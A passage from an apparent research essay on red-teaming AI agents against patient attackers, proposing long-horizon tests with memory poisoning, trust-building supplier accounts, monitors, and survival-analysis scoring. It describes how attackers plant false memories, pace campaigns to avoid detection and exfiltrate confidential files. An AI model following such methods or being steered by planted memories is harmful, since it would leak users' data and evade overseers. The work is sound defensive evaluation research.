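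GPT-Red's 84% against 13% doesn't contradict this opinion, because each scenario in that comparison was a single short attack. Human testers may not be patient either, since they usually work to a contract and a deadline, and a two-week engagement is too short to build a year's reputation.

Automated red teams could also learn slow methods from real attacks. OpenAI says it can feed techniques it sees outsiders using into its automated attacker for Atlas. That would help against patient attackers only after someone had caught one, and the most careful campaigns would enter the training data last.

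### Which threats the tests exaggerate and which they understate

Automated red teams are likely to overstate the risk of attacks that an outsider would have to develop on a live, closely monitored agent. An outsider who sends one malicious email to a company's internal assistant can't read its reasoning or discard a hundred failed attempts first. The overstatement is greatest for attacks that are easy to detect, and smaller for public products that the outsider can practise on in private.

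The tests are likely to understate the risk of attacks that need a history with the target. Examples include a supplier that exploits its clean record, planted content that takes effect weeks later, and an intruder who keeps access through an upgrade. If every test episode starts from nothing, an attacker can't build that history, however many queries it makes.

OpenAI measured a success rate of under 4% for GPT-5.6. That single rate may be too high for an email from a stranger and too low for one from a contact the agent has dealt with for a year.

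## How to test an agent against patient attackers

To measure attack success rates separately for strangers and for contacts the agent has dealt with for a year, a developer needs a test in which the attacker can build a history with the agent. The agent's memory and the attacker's record must carry over between sessions, and the attacker must be free to choose when to attack and face a penalty if detected. Financial regulators have faced a similar problem with human red teams, and statisticians have long had methods for events that may happen only after a study ends.

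### What existing tools leave out

PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming toolkit, is a common starting point. Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) rates it highly for running and scoring multi-turn conversations. But PyRIT works only with the text a model returns. It doesn't track an agent's state or observe its tool calls, so a tester can learn that a model agreed to remember something false, but not whether the agent saved it. Although it can hold long conversations, it has no built-in way to detect that an agent's behaviour is drifting.

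Researchers use collections of agent runs to test whether a monitor can recognise unsafe behaviour, and the runs in many of these collections are also short. *AgentDoG2* compares six earlier collections, which average between 1.5 and 7 tool calls per run, with its own, which averages 49.

Recent benchmarks for memory poisoning come closer to testing patience. Yang and colleagues carry memory across as many as 60 sessions, and *Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) carries it across as many as 100. In both, the attacker acts once and the experimenters decide how long the planted text stays dormant. AgentLAB gives attackers more moves, and Jiang and colleagues let testers change the number of turns. A test of patience would have to combine these features and penalize the attacker for being detected.

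### Keeping state and compressing time

A test environment for patient attackers has to preserve whatever they could build on. For an office agent, that includes the agent's long-term memory, the mailbox, the attacker's account and correspondence, and any permissions granted along the way. The environment should also preserve the defenders' logs, because a careful attacker may need to avoid leaving a pattern in them.

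Saving copies of the agent makes this less work. In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) exposed an agent to planted text once, saved its state after zero, two and four unrelated sessions, and gave each copy the same task. Among cases where the agent had initially kept the planted rule, the share in which it followed the rule fell between zero and four sessions, from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because the copies shared a history, differences between histories could not explain the drop. With each model, the attack went from success to failure in nine cases and from failure to success in three.

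Das and colleagues found no such decline over 100 sessions, but they tuned their attacks to each memory system and tested a different agent with a different goal. A developer therefore can't assume that a rate of decay measured on someone else's agent will apply to their own.

Carrying state over also makes it harder to tell what caused a success. In one experiment with planted images, Wang, Feng and colleagues counted six later successes where their check had found no planted rule in memory. Either the check missed the rule or the attack worked some other way. A useful control is to run the same attack on an agent without memory. When Das and colleagues did this, the success rate was 5% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0% with GPT-5-mini. With memory, it was 80% to 100% for Gemini and 15% to 85% for GPT-5-mini, depending on the memory system.

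A compressed clock lets months of simulated time pass in hours by jumping from one event to the next. The developer still has to run every session, but doesn't have to wait through the nights and weekends between them. Everything that depends on time has to use the same clock, including the dates on emails, the expiry of passwords and the deletion of old logs. If an alarm that counts requests per hour keeps running on real time, a careful six-month campaign will look like a sudden burst.

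The attacker should be able to skip a quiet month with a single action, so that waiting doesn't use up its turns. The attacker should still face the risk of detection for every day it skips. Because the time is simulated, the test leaves out any change that nobody has written into it, such as a new version of the model or a user who gradually stops checking the agent's work.

### How regulators test banks

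The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial companies that the authorities select to undergo threat-led penetration tests. Testers imitate particular kinds of attacker on the company's live systems, and most of its staff don't know about the test. TIBER-EU, a framework published by the European Central Bank (ECB), describes how to run such tests.

The active phase, in which the testers carry out their attacks, must last at least 12 weeks under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (European Commission, 2025), which contains DORA's binding rules for these tests. TIBER-EU (ECB, 2025) sets the same minimum. Twelve weeks is long for a security test but shorter than Mandiant's median dwell time of 122 days for espionage. The testers must also cover at least three scenarios, and if they ran three in sequence in a 12-week phase, each would get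 four weeks on average.

The ECB acknowledges that real attackers may have months to prepare and don't face the testers' legal and ethical limits. Both texts therefore allow "leg-ups", which is help that saves the testers time, such as access to an internal network or information about a system. The testers' plan lists the leg-ups they may need and the deadlines for providing them. If the testers miss a milestone, the few people at the company who know about the test can hand over the relevant leg-up. The ECB requires a log of leg-ups and forbids giving the testers direct access to their final target or switching off security controls.

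Live exercises include real employees, real monitoring and details that a simulation leaves out. They can also crash a critical system or expose customers' data, and the testers have to remove every backdoor they installed afterwards. Qualified people are also scarce. MFSA's *Comparing the TIBER EU Framework with Other Established Non EU TLPT Frameworks* (2026), a paper from Malta's financial regulator, cites a Bank of Italy study that found a shortage in Italy.

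A live exercise also runs each scenario only once, so it can't give a success rate. After the test, attackers and defenders discuss what the attackers could have achieved with more time and resources, but their conclusions are informed opinions, not measurements. For AI agents, a few live exercises would be most useful for checking a simulation, for instance by showing how quickly real employees notice a strange email. Testers can then run the simulation the hundreds of times needed to estimate a success rate.

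### Starting the attacker midway

Testers could give the attacker a head start, such as a supplier's account with fifty honestly fulfilled orders, or an entry in the agent's memory that describes the attacker as a regular contact. The attacker would begin from there, much as the Go-Explore algorithm returned to saved positions in a game. This saves the sessions needed to build that record and exposes weaknesses that the attacker might never have reached by itself.

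An attack's measured success rate depends on whether the test gives the attacker a trusted account at the start. If 40% of attacks from a trusted account succeed, but only 10% of attackers could earn such an account without being noticed, the overall success rate is 4%. That is the better estimate of the danger from a typical attacker, but the 40% is also worth reporting because it shows how badly the agent handles a trusted contact who turns dishonest.

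Testing each stage separately also reduces the number of runs needed. If a campaign has three stages and each succeeds 10% of the time, a thousand runs of the full campaign would produce one success on average. A hundred runs of each stage, 300 in all, would produce about ten successes per stage. Multiplying the three rates then gives an estimate of the whole campaign's success rate.

Testing an attack in stages works only if each stage starts from positions that attackers actually reached in the previous stage. A history written by the developer may be cleaner or more persuasive than any attacker would manage. A test that starts midway also can't show whether an attacker would have chosen to do the early work.

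### Rewards that an attacker can't farm

To train an attacker that finds the whole campaign by itself, a developer can reward intermediate stages. But the attacker may then collect those rewards and ignore the final goal. Suppose it earns 1 point for each false memory it plants and 10 for stealing a file, which ends the episode. Planting one memory and then stealing the file earns 11 points, while planting 30 memories without stealing the file earns 30.

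Paying for each stage only once limits the damage. A more thorough solution is to pay the attacker for improving its position and take the payment back when the position is lost or the episode ends. If the status of a trusted contact is worth 4 points, the attacker gains 4 on earning it and loses 4 at the end, whether or not the theft succeeds. The payments cancel out, so the total score depends only on the theft, but the attacker still gets an early signal that it is making progress. With a discount factor γ, the payment at each step has to be

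γ·Φ(next position) − Φ(current position)

where Φ is the value that the developer assigns to a position, with Φ = 0 at the end of the episode. As with any stage reward, the developer still has to guess which positions are valuable.

*Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi et al., 2026) trains an attacker to negotiate with an agent, using only the attacker's profit as the reward, with no intermediate rewards. In one game, the two sides divide 100 units and each has costs of 30. Training raised the attacker's average profit from 20.25 to 39.10 against GPT-5.2, and from 20.5 to 65 against GPT-OSS-120B. A profit of 65 means that the attacker took 95 units and left the agent with a loss of 25. The attackers learned to probe for information and make false commitments, although nobody had told them to.

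No judge awards points for suspicious-looking behaviour, so the attacker cannot score by fooling one. But each game is a single negotiation with limited turns, and even the untrained attacker made a profit of about 20, so it got useful feedback from the start. A campaign that succeeds only after months of work would give almost no feedback. A sensible compromise is to train the attacker with rewards for completing each stage, but measure its success only by the final harm.

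### Making detection matter

A detection budget is the number of alarms an attacker can set off before it loses its account and everything it has planted. The budget could be one if the defenders would expel the attacker the first time they discover it. It could be larger for an attacker with several identities, provided that discovering one doesn't expose the others.

The monitor that raises the alarms needs to check for more than failed tasks or erratic behaviour. Wang, Feng and colleagues examined later sessions in which the agent had kept a planted rule. In about 56% of them, on average, the agent made the choice the attacker wanted while completing the user's task and showing no other sign of trouble. The monitor also needs a limit on false alarms. Otherwise, a developer could stop every patient attacker in the test with a monitor that blocks all new suppliers, including legitimate ones.

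In the finance tests, detection doesn't normally end the exercise. If employees notice the testers, the company proposes a way to continue in secret. As a last resort, the testers can be caught, released and allowed to resume. Continuing makes good use of an expensive exercise, but it removes much of the penalty for carelessness. In a simulated test, the developer can avoid this trade-off by scoring the campaign as over at the first detection and letting a copy continue to learn more from it.

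A realistic monitor adds to the cost of every session, and its settings affect the result. It may also fail to reproduce what human defenders do after an alarm, such as searching a year of old email for related messages. Developers should therefore report results for at least two levels of monitoring.

### Measuring time to success

An attack that hasn't worked by the deadline might have worked the next day. Statisticians call such a case "censored", meaning the event had not happened when observation stopped. Recording it as proof of resistance would be a mistake, because the test may have been too short.

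*Helpful to a Fault* applies survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with censored cases, to red teaming. The paper measures time by the number of strategies that its attacker, STING, has tried. The same formulas work for sessions or weeks. If T is the time of the first success, then:

- The discovery curve is D(t) = P(T ≤ t), the chance of a success by time t.
- The hazard is h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t), the chance of a first success at time t if there has been none before.
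- Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery, or RMJD, is D(1) + D(2) + … + D(L), where L is the last period of the test.

In this invented example, a red team runs 20 campaigns against each of two agents for four weeks.

| Week | Agent A: new successes | Agent A: hazard | Agent A: discovery | Agent B: new successes | Agent B: hazard | Agent B: discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
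| 2 | 2 | 17% | 50% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0 | 0% | 50% | 4 | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 0 | 0% | 50% | 6 | 38% | 50% |

Both agents end with an attack success rate of 50%. RMJD is 1.9 for Agent A and 0.7 for Agent B, so Agent B looks more robust because attacks on it took longer to succeed. But the hazard for Agent A has fallen to zero while the hazard for Agent B is rising, so Agent B could easily have the higher attack success rate by week 6. RMJD gives early successes more weight, which suits a developer who worries about attacks that take little effort, but a test of patient attackers should report it alongside the full curve.

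Campaigns may also stop at different times, for example because money runs out. Suppose 4 of 20 campaigns succeed by week 4, 6 stop at that point, and 5 of the remaining 10 succeed by week 8. Counting the six stopped campaigns as failures gives a success rate of 45%, and leaving them out gives 64%. The Kaplan–Meier method, which *Helpful to a Fault* uses for its curves, finds the share of campaigns still running in each period that did not succeed, then multiplies these shares together. Here, 16/20 × 5/10 = 40% do not succeed, so the estimated success rate is 60%. This assumes the stopped campaigns would have gone about as well as those that continued.

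Detected campaigns should be counted as failures rather than censored, because detection prevents a later success instead of just leaving it unobserved. If defenders detect 50 of 100 campaigns in the first week and 25 of the other 50 succeed in the second, the success rate is 25%. Treating the detected campaigns as censored would give 50%, which estimates the success rate if there were no detection.

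Developers should report attackers' success at several horizons and give every attacker the same amount of computing at each. For example, an attacker with 1,000 model calls could use them to rehearse a single message 1,000 times or to make ten calls in each of 100 sessions.

### Why a short test can't predict a long campaign

A two-week test can't reliably predict how often attacks would succeed over a year, because some attacks can't succeed until after the test ends. Suppose a steady attack has a 1% chance of success every week. Its chance of success within 52 weeks is 1 − 0.99⁵², or 41%. Now suppose a late attack has no chance in the first four weeks, while the attacker earns trust, and a 5% chance in every week after that. Its chance of success within 52 weeks is 1 − 0.95⁴⁸, or 91%.

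A two-week test would measure a success rate of about 2% for the steady attack and exactly 0% for the late attack. Even a four-week test would never record a success for the late attack, however many times the developer repeated it. Repeating the test makes the estimate for the first four weeks more precise but provides no information about week 5.

Extrapolation is also unreliable even when the hazard is constant. If 60 two-week runs produce no successes, the true two-week success rate could be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker would have a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in a year.

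The horizon should therefore extend past any point where the agent's situation is known to change. For the agent that pays only suppliers with six months of clean history, the simulated clock has to run for more than six months, or some attackers have to start with that history.

### A worked example: an office email agent

The agent being tested might, for example, have long-term memory and read, draft and send email for an office manager. The closest existing example is the email assistant in *Trojan Hippo Bench*. In that benchmark, an attack succeeds if the agent sends the attacker an email containing all the private details in the user's message. A program can largely check this without using another model as a judge.

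In the proposed test, the attacker controls the email account of one small supplier and wants the agent to send it a marked confidential file. One such file is in the mailbox from the start. Another, worth ten times as much, arrives on a random day after session 60, so an attacker has a reason to save a working attack. The test lasts 100 sessions, one for each working day, which represents 20 weeks. The developer records when an attacker reaches each of four stages:

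1. The agent replies to the supplier.
2. The agent's memory contains something that the attacker wanted it to remember.
3. The agent retrieves that memory in a later session.
4. The agent sends a confidential file to the attacker.

A monitor reads all mail to and from outsiders, and a simulated manager checks one in twenty messages the agent sends. The first confirmed alarm ends the campaign. The developer adjusts the monitor until it blocks no more than 2% of honest suppliers over the 100 sessions.

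Four attackers, all using the same model and the same amount of computing, take part:

- The stranger gets one session with a fresh agent and spends its whole budget on rehearsing one attack.
- The repeater makes a new attempt in each session, but the agent's memory and the supplier's record reset every time.
- The free attacker keeps everything it builds and can write, wait or attack in any session.
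- The attacker with a leg-up takes over an honest supplier's account after 50 sessions and has one session to attack.

The developer also runs the full 100 sessions with a supplier that stays honest. The developer uses these runs to measure how often the agent leaks a file by mistake, to adjust the monitor, and to supply the accounts for the leg-up.

With 150 runs per attacker, the test would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 15%. Das and colleagues used 60 runs for each of their main figures. They also found that the order of harmless sessions mattered a great deal. When they repeated one attack 20 times with the sessions shuffled, against an agent that simply keeps its recent conversations, 14 runs reached a 100% success rate and the other six had much lower rates. Each of the 150 runs should therefore have its own calendar of ordinary email,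 and all four attackers should face the same 150 calendars.

The repeater, the free attacker and the honest supplier need up to 15,000 sessions each, and the other two attackers need 150 each, for a total of up to 45,300 sessions. At an assumed 20 cents per session, the test would cost up to about $9,000.

Rehearsal could nearly double the cost. Das and colleagues improved each attack over as many as 40 rounds, with eight drafts per round. If all 320 drafts needed a full 100-session run, a single search would take 32,000 sessions and cost about $6,400. Das and colleagues did not run their full search against GPT-5 because of the cost. Rehearsing from saved states would be cheaper because most drafts would need only a few sessions.

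Before starting, the developer should decide what would count as a gap. A reasonable rule is that the free attacker's success rate after 100 sessions must exceed that of both the stranger and the repeater by at least ten percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero. These invented results would meet it:

| Attacker | Success after 1 session | After 10 sessions | After 50 sessions | After 100 sessions |
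|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 4% | – | – | – |
| Repeater | 4% | 8% | 11% | 12% |
| Free attacker | 2% | 4% | 16% | 29% |
| Attacker with a leg-up | 27% | – | – | – |

After ten sessions, the equivalent of a two-week test, the free attacker was behind the repeater. By the end, it led by about 17 points, with a confidence interval of roughly 8 to 26. Retries can't explain this lead, because the repeater had 100 of them.

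The free attacker could still have delayed without gaining anything from it. To check, the developer can reload the state from sessions in which it waited and make it attack immediately. Waiting helped if these immediate attacks score lower on average than the attacker's eventual attacks in the same sessions.

If instead the attacker with a leg-up succeeded in 27% of runs and the free attacker in only 4%, the agent would have a weakness that the free attacker had failed to exploit. The developer would then check whether the monitor had stopped the free attacker partway or the attacker had never tried to earn trust. If it had never tried, both the agent and the red team's training would need work.

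If the repeater and the free attacker both ended at 12%, the test would show no gap, but the confidence interval would still include differences of up to about seven percentage points in either direction. The result would also apply only to this attacker and to campaigns of up to 20 weeks.

### How these tests can mislead

The easiest way to produce a slow attack is to script it. Das and colleagues, and Wang, Feng and colleagues, chose the delays in their experiments, which is a good way to measure how long planted text keeps working. But a scripted delay can't show whether an automated attacker would choose to wait, or would adjust its pace to the defender as the BRICKSTORM intruders did. A script can also make the attack more likely to succeed. In the main experiment in *MemHarmBench*, the user's task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and the agent got a second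 prompt if it hadn't saved the planted rule the first time. The later success rates are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would save such a rule unprompted.

Unrealistic background activity can bias the result in either direction. Yang and colleagues found that planted text worked better in emptier memories, but the monitor may also notice the attacker's messages more easily in a nearly empty mailbox. Das and colleagues generated their harmless sessions from invented personas and timelines. A company could instead make the test's background messages match the volume and mix of its own email, including newsletters, mistakes and unusual requests from other suppliers.

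The environment may also look like a test. EU rules keep most of a bank's employees from knowing about a test attack, because people who expect an attack are more alert. A model that recognises a simulated office might likewise be more careful than it is in real use.

A weak fast attacker would also make the comparison unfair, so the stranger in the email test should use the developer's best fast attack, not a fixed template like AgentLAB's.

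Small scoring errors also add up over long tests. If a judge wrongly flags a theft in one session out of a thousand, about 10% of 100-session runs will contain a false success, compared with 0.1% of single-session runs. That alone could produce the ten-point gap the developer was looking for. The runs with the honest supplier would reveal the problem, because the judge would flag thefts there too.
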